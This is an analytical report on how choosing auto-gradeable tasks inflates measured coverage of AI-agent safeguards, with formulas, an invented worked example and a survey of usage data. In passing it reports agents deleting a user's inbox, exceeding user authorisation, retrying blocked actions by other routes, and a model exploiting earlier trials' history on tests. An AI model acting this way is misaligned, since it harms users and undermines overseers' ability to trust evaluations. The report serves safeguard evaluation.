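# Estimating how much gradeable-task selection inflates agent safeguard coverage

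## How automatic grading decides which agent tasks are tested

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code, send messages, change files or move money. A filter can still remove a harmful sentence after a chatbot writes it, but an agent may have acted before anyone looks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting a file, sending an email and completing a payment as actions that no later filter can undo. Many irreversible actions are harmless, since sending an email is often the purpose of a task. The concern is hazardous actions, meaning irreversible or otherwise harmful actions that the user did not authorise.

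An agent asked to tidy a mailbox can delete a folder of old correspondence that looks like clutter, and without a backup the user can't recover it. Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had run an agent in a test inbox for weeks without trouble, as Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). In the real inbox, the agent lost the instruction to ask first and deleted everything. The OECD puts the loss at hundreds of emails in its incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Li and colleagues link the case to context compaction, the automatic summarising of an agent's working history when it grows too long, which can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They found no benchmark that tests for this.

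A safeguard is a mechanism that blocks an agent's action or holds it for approval. It may be a permission rule, a classifier that rates each action for danger, or a person who has to click "allow". Developers test safeguards on test suites, which are fixed sets of tasks run before or outside real use. A suite that others can also use is usually called a benchmark. If a developer reports that a safeguard stops 91 percent of hazardous actions, that figure describes the tasks in the suite. Whether it also describes the work people give to agents depends on how tasks are chosen for suites, and a common requirement is that a program can grade them.

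### What makes a task gradeable

A gradeable task is one whose outcome a program can check without human judgement. In practice this comes down to four conditions.

For automatic grading, a program must be able to inspect the task's end state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a program can check.

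The grading program also needs a rule for which results to accept. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains one common method, final-state evaluation. The test writer records a correct sequence of tool calls, which produces a target state, and the agent passes if its own run ends in an equivalent state, even if it took different steps. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a set of task-writing rules drawn from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers a rough test of whether a task is precise enough. If two experts each wrote a checking program from the task description, any solution that passed one program should pass the other. A request to make a game more fun fails this test, and Bercovich tells task writers to reject tasks like it.

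Testers also need to be able to reset a task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task, and every trial has to begin from the same clean state. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. For a similar reason, Bercovich rules out tasks that rely on live external services, since a change to a website can change the task.

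Finally, the result cannot depend on how outside people react, because testers cannot return a landlord or a client to a starting state and run the conversation again. Test builders often have an AI model play the person, as the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench does with its customers, but the score then reflects how the agent deals with the model.

This report calls a task ungradeable if it has no automatic check, although people or an AI judge may still assess it. Whether a task is gradeable has little to do with how difficult it is. Terminal-Bench includes building a Linux kernel from source, for example, but a two-line reply to an offended client would be hard to turn into a Terminal-Bench task.

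### A bug fix and a refund

Two ordinary requests show what the conditions let through.

| Condition | Fixing a bug that has tests | Negotiating a refund by email |
|---|---|---|
| End state to inspect | The tests pass or fail | A thread of messages, perhaps a promise of money later |
| Accepted result | The failing tests pass and the others still do | Full refund, part refund, voucher or giving up, depending on the user |
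| Reset | Restore the code from a copy | Nobody can unsend the messages |
| Outside people | None | A merchant whose replies decide what happens next |

The bug fix is a clear example of a gradeable task. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of such problems, taken from public Python projects. As long as the agent works on a copy of the code, its bad edits affect only that copy. In the refund negotiation, the agent cannot take back a message once it is sent. It might accept a poor offer, disclose bank details, admit fault on the user's behalf or cancel the order, and the merchant is entitled to act on any of these. A tester can reset a task only if they can undo whatever the agent did, so choosing tasks that can be reset tends to select against irreversible actions.

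It is reasonable to expect that ungradeable work involves more irreversible actions, but only counts from real use can settle this. A sandbox (an isolated test environment) can imitate irreversible actions. Deleting a folder in a copied mailbox is a fair test of whether a safeguard stops deletions, even though the tester restores the folder afterward. It is much harder to imitate actions that are irreversible because other people have read the message or banked the money. Coding can also be unsafe outside the test, where the same agent may have access to a live database. Even if ungradeable work does involve more irreversible actions, safeguards will not necessarily do worse there. A rule that holds every outgoing email for approval could catch every bad message in a negotiation, provided the user reads each one.

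People do give agents work of the second type. Goldman describes an executive, Bret Greenstein, whose agent successfully arranged a dry-cleaning pickup. It contacted the cleaner, settled the time over several emails, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection and reported back. To turn this into a repeatable test, a builder would have to simulate the cleaner, the inbox and the camera.

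Builders can also change a task until it can be graded automatically. In the refund example in Anthropic's guide, the agent works for the company and handles a frustrated customer. A program checks that the ticket is resolved and that a refund of no more than 100 went through, while an AI judge rates the agent's empathy. A suite can therefore list "refund" as a topic without including the version in which an agent bargains with a stranger, and a comparison by topic alone would miss the difference.

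### The filter in published benchmarks

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. They classified each one by how it is scored and where the agent runs.

| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Environment | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 28 | Sandbox | 34 |
| AI judge | 7 | Container with real tools | 4 |
| Rules and judge combined | 4 | Live systems | 1 |
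| Human-written rubrics | 1 | Tools imitated by an AI model | 1 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues call AI judging the dominant paradigm, which does not fit their own count of 7 in 40. The count is the better guide because it rests on a benchmark-by-benchmark coding that they released for others to audit. They also found little testing of irreversible actions. Only three benchmarks focus mainly on their risk category for lasting consequences to physical systems, bank accounts and legal standing, and all three test simulated robots or other embodied agents on physical hazards. Some benchmarks in other categories do involve money. For example, AgentDojo, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, includes banking tasks.

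The census counts benchmarks rather than tasks and covers only what was left after selection, so it cannot show which tasks the builders considered and dropped. The builders' own rules are more informative about that. Keren and colleagues, who generate customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom firms, define a valid task as one that is correct and verifiable, meaning that a program can check success without subjective judgement. Under this definition, the refund negotiation is invalid, regardless of its place in people's work.

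EvolveTool-Bench gives a rare view of the tasks that fall away. It tests agents that write their own software tools, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, count only tasks with a deterministic check. Of 99 tasks, they set aside 11 that involve a mock web service, because the checks are unfinished, and 24 are warm-up tasks that carry no grade by design. That leaves 64, of which 51 have a check. The 13 without one are unevenly spread:

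- 7 of the 16 adversarial tasks, which present edge cases or malformed input
- 4 of the 8 composition tasks, which require the agent to chain several tools or capabilities
- 2 of the 40 remaining tasks

Adversarial and composition tasks make up 38 percent of the 64 tasks but only 25 percent of the 51 that count. The benchmark measures capability, not safety, and the sample is small. Still, the checking requirement clearly changed the mix of tasks, and most of those lost were adversarial or composition tasks.

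Benchmark builders filter for automatically gradeable tasks even when they start from real use. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) draws on public user cases from the internet, sorted into 104 scenarios, but requires answers that stay the same over time and can be verified by simple text matching. *JarvisBench* (2026), a benchmark about when an agent needs its user's input, collected 2,038 candidate tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded those that needed dense interaction throughout or depended on unstable services. Most of the candidates had presumably already passed a similar filter, since they came from other benchmarks.

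*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the decision to automate grading can create "selection pressure" towards whatever machines can readily score. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to treat automation as an explicit design choice. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents and of safeguards, but the Network expects many of its practices to apply to agents too.

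### Why test builders keep the filter

There are good reasons for this filter, and a suite without it could easily be worse. The first is repeatability. A developer who changes a safeguard needs the tasks and the grading to stay the same to tell whether the change helped. If the grader's verdicts drift between two runs, that drift alone may explain a small improvement in the score. Bercovich asks that a checking program pass hundreds of reruns without a single failure, a standard no human panel could meet.

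The money and time that testing takes matter at least as much. Hazardous actions may be rare, so a tester may need thousands of runs to see enough of them. Anthropic describes human grading as expensive, slow and often dependent on scarce experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about draft guidance, says automated benchmarks are particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, though they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Irreversible actions also raise an ethical problem, because testers should not let an unproven agent send real payments to strangers to learn whether the safeguard intervenes.

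Program checks also avoid the errors of AI judges, which can be inconsistent and favour longer answers. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy leave unchecked tasks out of their score so that no agent gets credit for an answer that merely looks right. The equivalent mistake in testing a safeguard would be to record a hazardous action as harmless because the agent explained it well.

The filter therefore gives a trustworthy measurement of a narrower range of work. Anthropic recommends program checks wherever possible, but also cautions that automated tests can create "false confidence" if they do not match how people use the agent.

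### Missing tasks and wrong grades

Critics of benchmarks often conflate two faults that need different fixes. Task selection leaves some kinds of work out of the suite, while grading error gives the wrong verdict on a task the suite includes.

The mailbox can illustrate both. Suppose a suite includes the tidying task, and the checking program only confirms that every folder still exists. An agent that deletes a folder and then creates an empty one with the same name will pass. This is a grading error that a better check would fix. Now suppose the checks are perfect, but no task in the suite has the agent write to anyone outside the company. The score will be accurate for every task in the suite, but it won't measure how the agent handles email to outsiders, and improving the checks can't change that.

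Much of the published criticism concerns grading and other defects in the included tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that 15.3 percent of 150 recorded failures were wrong verdicts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that, of ten agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in how their tasks test the intended ability and seven had flaws in how their grades reflect success. Such findings are reasons to correct a score, but they cannot show how it would change if the suite covered other work.

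Reducing one of the two faults can also make the other worse. A builder who removes every task with a doubtful check will have fewer grading errors but a narrower suite, a trade-off that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy made openly. A suite known for clean grading may therefore be further from real use.

How much task selection changes a safeguard's reported coverage is still unknown. No published study appears to compare one safeguard's coverage on gradeable tasks with its coverage across the full range of real work. Existing research addresses parts of the problem. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps agent benchmarks to occupations. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that because benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, they can both overstate and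 understate what agents do in deployment. In a companion post, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, they explain that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, which raises scores, while an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA can lower them.

Their argument is about capability, but estimates of safeguard coverage could also be too high or too low. Reported coverage will be too high if a developer tunes a classifier to the kinds of deletion that test suites contain. It may equally be too low, because 17 of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' census rely on harmful requests or planted attacks, which are probably rarer than mistakes in everyday work and may be harder to stop.

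*OSGuard* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests guardrails, a kind of safeguard, on agents that operate a computer. The best guardrail judged single actions with 79.9 percent accuracy and did substantially worse on actions taken from full task runs. Accuracy differs from coverage because it also credits the guardrail for harmless actions it correctly allows. Both sets of actions come from a benchmark, so the drop shows that a safeguard's score can depend heavily on the setting, but not how much of that is due to the tasks nobody could grade.

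## Define the coverage figure and its inflation

Safeguard coverage is the share of hazardous actions that a safeguard stops, in a stated population of tasks. Inflation is coverage on the test suite minus coverage in real use, so it is negative if the safeguard does worse on the suite than in real use. Two developers could apply these definitions to the same logs and get different numbers if they disagree about what counts as one action, which actions go into the denominator, or whose tasks they want to describe. People who work on agents also use the word "coverage" for three different things.

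### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage sometimes means that a safeguard is present. For instance, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that 80 percent of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

A safeguard can be present and still miss most of what it should stop. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The prompt was the safeguard, but only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, both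 percentages measure how often the safeguard stops the action, which is what a claim like "stops 91 percent" describes.

The third meaning describes the test suite rather than the safeguard. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* defines coverage as the share of paths in a classification of work that at least one benchmark task touches. Together, the 43 benchmarks it examines touch 56.5 percent of work domains and 85.4 percent of skills. These percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities, so a single task seems to be enough to count a whole job family. The number of tasks matters little. GDPval touches 47.8 percent of domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop touches 8.7 percent with 12,251. "Category coverage" is a better name for this measure, because a suite can touch every category of work even if the safeguard under test stops nothing.

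### What to count

It is safer to treat all attempts at the same harm within a task as one hazardous action than to count each tool call separately. That action counts as stopped only if no attempt took effect. A task is one request from a user, together with everything the agent does to carry it out. Logs usually record tool calls, but agents retry. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for another route, as Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The system turns to the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Suppose an agent tries to delete a shared folder three times and succeeds on the third attempt. Counting by tool call would show that the safeguard stopped two of three hazardous actions, even though the folder was deleted.

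Sessions are too coarse a unit, since one session can contain several tasks and a long one gives the agent more opportunities to do harm. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These figures cannot be converted into coverage, because they count the harm that got through but not how many hazardous actions the agents attempted.

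The denominator of coverage is the number of hazardous actions, not the number of tasks. In the example below, 100,000 tasks produce 1,060 hazardous actions, so at least 98.9 percent of tasks would end without harm even without a safeguard. A developer who reported the share of tasks that end without harm could make almost any safeguard look excellent.

The denominator also excludes irreversible actions that the user wanted. Anthropic measures blocks of these actions separately, as part of the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. This rate was 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls. Coverage is one minus the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through.

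A reviewer has to judge which actions the user authorised, and reasonable reviewers will disagree. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic treats this as hazardous because the user may have meant only the local copies. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A reviewer who gives agents the benefit of the doubt would therefore tend to remove the actions that the safeguard is most likely to miss, and coverage would rise without any change to the safeguard.

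### Whose tasks the figure describes

Statistics Canada's manual *Survey Methods and Practices* (2003) separates the target population, which the client wants information about, from the survey population, which the survey actually reaches. Results apply only to the survey population. The manual defines a target population by its type of unit, place and period. For an agent, this might be "all tasks that employees of one company gave its agent between July and September 2026". The period matters because the mix of users can change fast. Anthropic reports that the user base of its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

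The manual notes that agencies often redefine the target population to fit what they can survey. A developer could do the same by defining the target population as gradeable tasks. The estimate would then not reflect any difference between gradeable and ungradeable tasks, though users would still give the agent both.

Coverage can vary considerably with the population of actions tested. Anthropic tested the same classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Coverage was 94.3 percent on the synthetic attempts and 83 percent on the real actions. The second figure is closer to real use, but the sample is small. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so harm that nobody noticed is missing from the denominator.

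Usage logs can misrepresent the target population too. In *TED-On* (2019), which sets out the errors that arise in research on online platform data, Sen, Flöck and colleagues point out that researchers can sample either users or the traces users leave, and that traces do not represent users equally. Statistics Canada gives a similar warning about surveys at a shop door, which count a person who comes twice as two visitors. With agents, a sample of tool calls gives extra weight to work that needs many calls, such as repeated file edits, so researchers whose target is tasks should ideally sample tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this weighting in its own sample and adds that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from business customers into sessions.

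### The formulas

The next step is to sort the target population into strata, for example by kind of work. For each stratum, p is its share of all tasks, λ is the number of hazardous actions per task, and c is the share of those actions that the safeguard stops. The symbol Σ means the sum over all strata.

real coverage = Σ pλc / Σ pλ

harm rate = 100,000 × Σ pλ(1 − c)

The first fraction divides the number of hazardous actions stopped per task by the number attempted. Statisticians call an estimate of this form a ratio estimator. *Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (Goel and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses one to find what share of Indian students learn in the language they speak at home. It divides the estimated number of such students by the estimated number of all students with valid answers, using the same survey for both. Since both numbers are estimates, both contribute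 to the uncertainty of the result. The same is true of safeguard coverage, because nobody has a full list of the hazardous actions that agents attempt.

A stratum's share of all hazardous actions is w = pλ / Σ pλ. Real coverage is then Σ wc, the average of c across strata, weighted by hazardous actions.

### An invented example

Suppose a company uses one agent for four kinds of work. The developer of the agent's safeguard reports a result from a suite of 1,000 gradeable cases, each with one hazardous action. In the table, c₁ is coverage on gradeable tasks and c₀ is coverage on ungradeable ones. The last column, g, is the share of real hazardous actions that occur in gradeable tasks. All the numbers are made up, and so is the safeguard's worse performance on ungradeable tasks.

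| Kind of work | Share of tasks (p) | Hazardous actions per 1,000 tasks | Suite cases | c₁ | c₀ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 4 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Office work | 20% | 8 | 150 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Customer messages | 20% | 20 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Finance | 10% | 30 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

On the suite, the safeguard stops 665 + 135 + 80 + 35 = 915 of 1,000 hazardous actions, so the developer reports 91.5 percent. For real use, coverage in each stratum is a mix of the two values, c = g·c₁ + (1 − g)·c₀. In customer messages, for example, it is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.64. Applied to 100,000 real tasks, this gives:

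| Kind of work | Hazardous actions | Share of hazardous actions (w) | Real coverage (c) | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 200 | 18.9% | 94% | 12 |
| Office work | 160 | 15.1% | 81% | 30 |
| Customer messages | 400 | 37.7% | 64% | 144 |
| Finance | 300 | 28.3% | 56% | 132 |
| All work | 1,060 | 100% | 70.0% | 318 |

Reported coverage is 91.5 percent and real coverage is 70.0 percent, so inflation is 21.5 points. Of the 1,060 hazardous actions per 100,000 tasks, about 318 get through, compared with the 90 expected from the reported figure. Software tasks make up 70 percent of the suite but account for less than a fifth of the real hazardous actions.

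An easy mistake is to weight the strata by their share of tasks instead of their share of hazardous actions. This would give 81.6 percent, nearly 12 points too high, because the many fairly safe software tasks would dominate the average.

Coverage can also fall when an agent becomes safer. If a better agent stopped attempting hazardous actions in software, 12 fewer hazardous actions would get past the safeguard, but coverage would fall from 70.0 to 64.4 percent because the safeguard catches software hazards most easily. Developers should therefore report the harm rate next to coverage.

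A larger suite with the same mix would not bring the reported figure closer to the truth. The usual 95 percent margin of error around 91.5 is about 1.7 points either way with 1,000 cases and would be about half a point with 10,000, but the interval would narrow around the wrong number. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains the general reason with an identity by the statistician Meng. The error of a sample average depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, how much the outcome varies, and the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample. In this example the correlation raises the reported coverage, because the kinds of action the safeguard stops are more likely to be in the suite. In a large population, even a slight correlation can greatly reduce the value of a sample. For estimating Donald Trump's vote share, *Six Statistical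 Senses* (2022) puts the value of a sample of 2.3 million potential voters at no more than that of about 400 people chosen at random who all answered truthfully.

### Splitting inflation into two parts

The 21.5 points have two sources that call for different remedies, and a little algebra separates them. Coverage in a stratum, g·c₁ + (1 − g)·c₀, can also take the form c₁ − (1 − g)(c₁ − c₀). In words, this is coverage on gradeable tasks minus a correction for the ungradeable part. Averaging over the strata with the weights w gives

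real coverage = Σ w·c₁ − Σ w(1 − g)(c₁ − c₀)

and subtracting this from suite coverage gives

inflation = [suite coverage − Σ w·c₁] + Σ w(1 − g)(c₁ − c₀)

The bracketed term comes from the mix of strata. Here Σ w·c₁ is 81.5 percent, so the mix accounts for 10.0 points. The remaining 11.5 points come from ungradeable tasks, with customer messages contributing 6.0 and finance 4.0. Software adds only 0.2, because most of its hazardous actions occur in gradeable tasks and the safeguard does almost as well on the rest.

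*Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) uses the same expression for the bias of a census average, multiplying the share of people left out by the difference between the average of those counted and the average of those missed. For safeguard coverage, leaving out 80 percent of a stratum's tasks causes no bias if the safeguard performs equally well on them, but leaving out 20 percent can matter if it performs much worse on those.

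Reweighting replaces the suite's mix with the weights w. This can remove the part in square brackets, but only if suite cases are as easy to stop as real hazardous actions in gradeable tasks of the same stratum. If the suite is mostly planted attacks and the hazardous actions in real use are mostly honest mistakes, some of the difference will remain after reweighting.

Reweighting cannot remove the part of the inflation due to ungradeable tasks, because that part depends on c₀ and the suite contains no case from which to estimate c₀. Uruguay's statistics office faced a similar limit after its 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3 percent of the population. The office corrected the headcount by adding about 350,000 people from administrative records. But those records lacked answers to most of the census questions, such as those on education and housing, and Ferreira and Goyeneche stress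 that known totals alone do not remove selection bias from such answers. Similarly, a company may know exactly how many customer messages its agent handles without knowing how often the safeguard fails in them.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition of this general type in 1955, and economists use a related one, the Oaxaca-Blinder method, to study wage gaps. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates that method to work on why a machine-learning model performs differently on two datasets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into a change in the mix of cases and a change in outcomes for similar cases. It isolates the change in outcomes by comparing both settings on the same distribution of cases. A suite of gradeable tasks does not allow this comparison with ungradeable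 tasks.

The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. If the developer first added ungradeable tasks to each stratum while keeping the suite's mix, coverage would fall from 91.5 to about 87.2 percent. Ungradeable tasks would then account for only 4.4 points and the mix for 17.2. The total is the same in either order, and neither split is uniquely correct. Starting with the mix is more practical because a developer can correct it with usage data alone, and the second part then shows how much error would remain after that correction.

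### When inflation is negative

Inflation can also be negative, and changing one number in the example is enough to make it so. Suppose the safeguard lets the agent edit files inside its project without review, as auto mode does, and many hazardous actions in gradeable software tasks are edits of this kind. Coverage on those tasks might then be 0.50 instead of 0.95. Ungradeable software work, such as changes to live systems, would still go through the classifier, so c₀ would stay at 0.90.

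Suite coverage drops to 60.0 percent because 700 of the 1,000 cases are software. Real coverage drops only to 63.2 percent because software produces less than a fifth of real hazardous actions. Inflation is now −3.2 points, with −13.0 from the mix and +9.8 from ungradeable tasks. The suite's figure implies that 424 hazardous actions get past the safeguard per 100,000 tasks, but the true number is about 390. Correcting only the mix would raise the estimate to 73.0 percent, which is further from the real 63.2 percent than the original 60.0 percent.

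## Describe what agents do in real use

To calculate real coverage, an analyst needs to know each kind of work's share of all tasks (p) and its number of hazardous actions per task (λ). A company that runs its own agent can get both from its logs. Outsiders have to rely on what AI providers publish, which is fairly good on task shares but contains almost nothing on hazardous actions.

Two public sources come closest to describing what agents do in real use. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets, describes what people use the AI model Claude for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes the individual actions agents take.

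### How the Economic Index is made

For the Index, researchers at Anthropic draw a random sample of users' conversations and have Claude answer a fixed list of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the process. The software, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar free-text answers into clusters. Claude then writes a short description of each cluster. To protect privacy, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and counts, not the conversations.

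For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The most common match in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors. An analyst can estimate p by adding up the tasks in strata like software, office work and finance.

An O*NET task describes the work but not what the agent could damage, so fixing a bug in a private copy of the code and fixing one on a live system count as the same task. O*NET also doesn't record whether a program could grade the result, so the Index cannot supply g, the share of hazardous actions that occur in gradeable tasks.

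The labels are approximate. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, added measures such as task success and the AI's autonomy. They compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback, and checked the labels for business traffic using internal and synthetic data. They call the results directionally accurate and warn against treating any of them as exact. Labels this accurate are good enough to tell whether software is a bigger category than finance, but measuring a hazard that occurs in 4 of 1,000 tasks requires much more precise labels.

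### Three editions in 2026

The January edition covers one week, 13 to 20 November 2025. Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer chat product, and a million records from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 32 percent of API records. The API records are probably closer to what agents do, since many businesses run their agents through the API. But each record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

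For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) drew samples of the same size from 5 to 12 February. The top ten tasks now made up only 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations, partly because coding moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. Coursework also fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as casual users signed up. An analyst who took p from Claude.ai alone would have seen software's share fall while agents were doing more software work.

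On the API, the top-ten share stayed at about a third even though coding grew. Claude Code splits a job into smaller calls, and Claude labels these as distinct tasks. Sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API work between November and February, as did automated trading and market monitoring. This work produces irreversible actions if the agent also sends the emails or places the trades.

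In the June edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week snapshots with sampling conversations every day. It also began to label what each conversation produces, using more than 30 types of output. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent.

June's autonomy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, are more useful for estimating hazards. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of this difference arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work. For example, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Two products with the same task shares can therefore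 have different hazard rates, because a user who writes one prompt has fewer chances to correct the agent before it acts.

The June edition of Anthropic's Index appears to be the latest, as its page still listed 26 June as the last update in mid-November 2026. Anthropic released a narrower study of scientific research on 5 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of their Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time. A description of a profession's work is therefore a poor substitute for data on which tasks its members give to agents.

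### What the tool-call study counted

Anthropic's February 2026 study sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from API traffic. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Claude classified 0.8 percent of the calls as irreversible (such as sending an email to a customer), 73 percent as having a human involved in some way, and 80 percent as coming from agents with a safeguard.

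The figure for human involvement is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement that was not there. Humans were also involved less often in complex work, in 67 percent of calls for the most complex goals compared with 87 percent for the simplest.

The 0.8 percent includes actions that users wanted and leaves out reversible hazardous actions, such as an agent changing a colleague's calendar without permission, so it is not a hazard rate. For irreversible hazards, λ is the number of irreversible actions per task multiplied by the share that the user did not authorise.

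In the invented example, customer messages might involve 250 irreversible actions per 1,000 tasks, of which 8 percent are unauthorised. That gives the 20 hazardous actions in the example's table. Finance might involve only 150, but with 20 percent unauthorised, which gives 30. Ranking the two by irreversible actions alone would put them in the wrong order. (For simplicity, this assumes that all hazardous actions in the example are irreversible.)

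The study gives one irreversible share for all fields together, so it doesn't show how hazards differ between them. Applying the same rate to every stratum would be the same as weighting by task shares, which overstates coverage in the example.

### Tasks, sessions or tool calls

The sampling unit also affects the shares. Because the study sampled tool calls, a coding job with 200 file edits was 100 times as likely to appear as a request that took two calls.

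An analyst can correct for this if the average number of calls per task is known. Let q be a stratum's share of tool calls and m its average number of calls per task. Then

p = (q/m) / Σ (q/m)

Suppose that in the example a software task takes 20 calls, an office or finance task takes 10, and a customer message takes 5.

| Kind of work | Calls per task (m) | Share of tool calls (q) | Share of tasks (p) |
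|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 | 71.4% | 50% |
| Office work | 10 | 14.3% | 20% |
| Customer messages | 5 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Finance | 10 | 7.1% | 10% |

If the analyst mistook the shares of calls for shares of tasks, estimated coverage would be 75.6 percent instead of 70.0. The estimated harm rate would be off by more, at 185 hazardous actions getting through per 100,000 tasks instead of 318. Both errors make the safeguard look better than it is, because it does best on the work with the most calls.

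Rates per call also need to be converted to rates per task. The average task in the example takes 14 calls, so if 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible, there would be about 11 irreversible actions per 100 tasks. There are 1.06 hazardous actions per 100 tasks, roughly a tenth as many.

No published source gives calls per task across fields. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's research on its own engineers, which found that Claude Code took around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. A task may involve more than 20 actions, since it can need several rounds of human input. Because the figure doubled so quickly, a conversion between calls and tasks based on old logs could be far off.

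Sampling by session avoids some of these problems, because researchers can follow an agent's work from start to finish. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Session data could show whether a user authorised a deletion, because it includes the user's earlier instructions. But Claude Code is overwhelmingly a coding product, so researchers can't use its sessions to estimate shares for customer messages or finance.

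The formulas use tasks as their unit. If the logs only record sessions, an analyst can split a sample of sessions into tasks by hand and use the average number of tasks per session in each stratum to convert sessions to tasks.

### Other providers and public chat logs

All the sources so far describe one company's models. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) provides a partial check by comparing Claude and ChatGPT queries across O*NET's 41 broad work activities. The two showed key similarities, and people rarely used either for negotiating with others, directing them or caring for them.

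This makes it less likely that Claude's users are unusual in the broad kinds of work they bring to AI. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the comparison counts queries, not actions. Agents built on other models could still differ in how often they attempt hazardous actions, even with the same mix of work. Negotiation's low share is not a reason to ignore it, because a small stratum can contribute many hazardous actions if its rate of such actions is high.

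Anyone can read the conversations in public chat logs such as WildChat. Three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic ran them on Claude data. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Such a log is useful for testing how to word a classifier's instructions but is a poor source for estimating each task's share of use.

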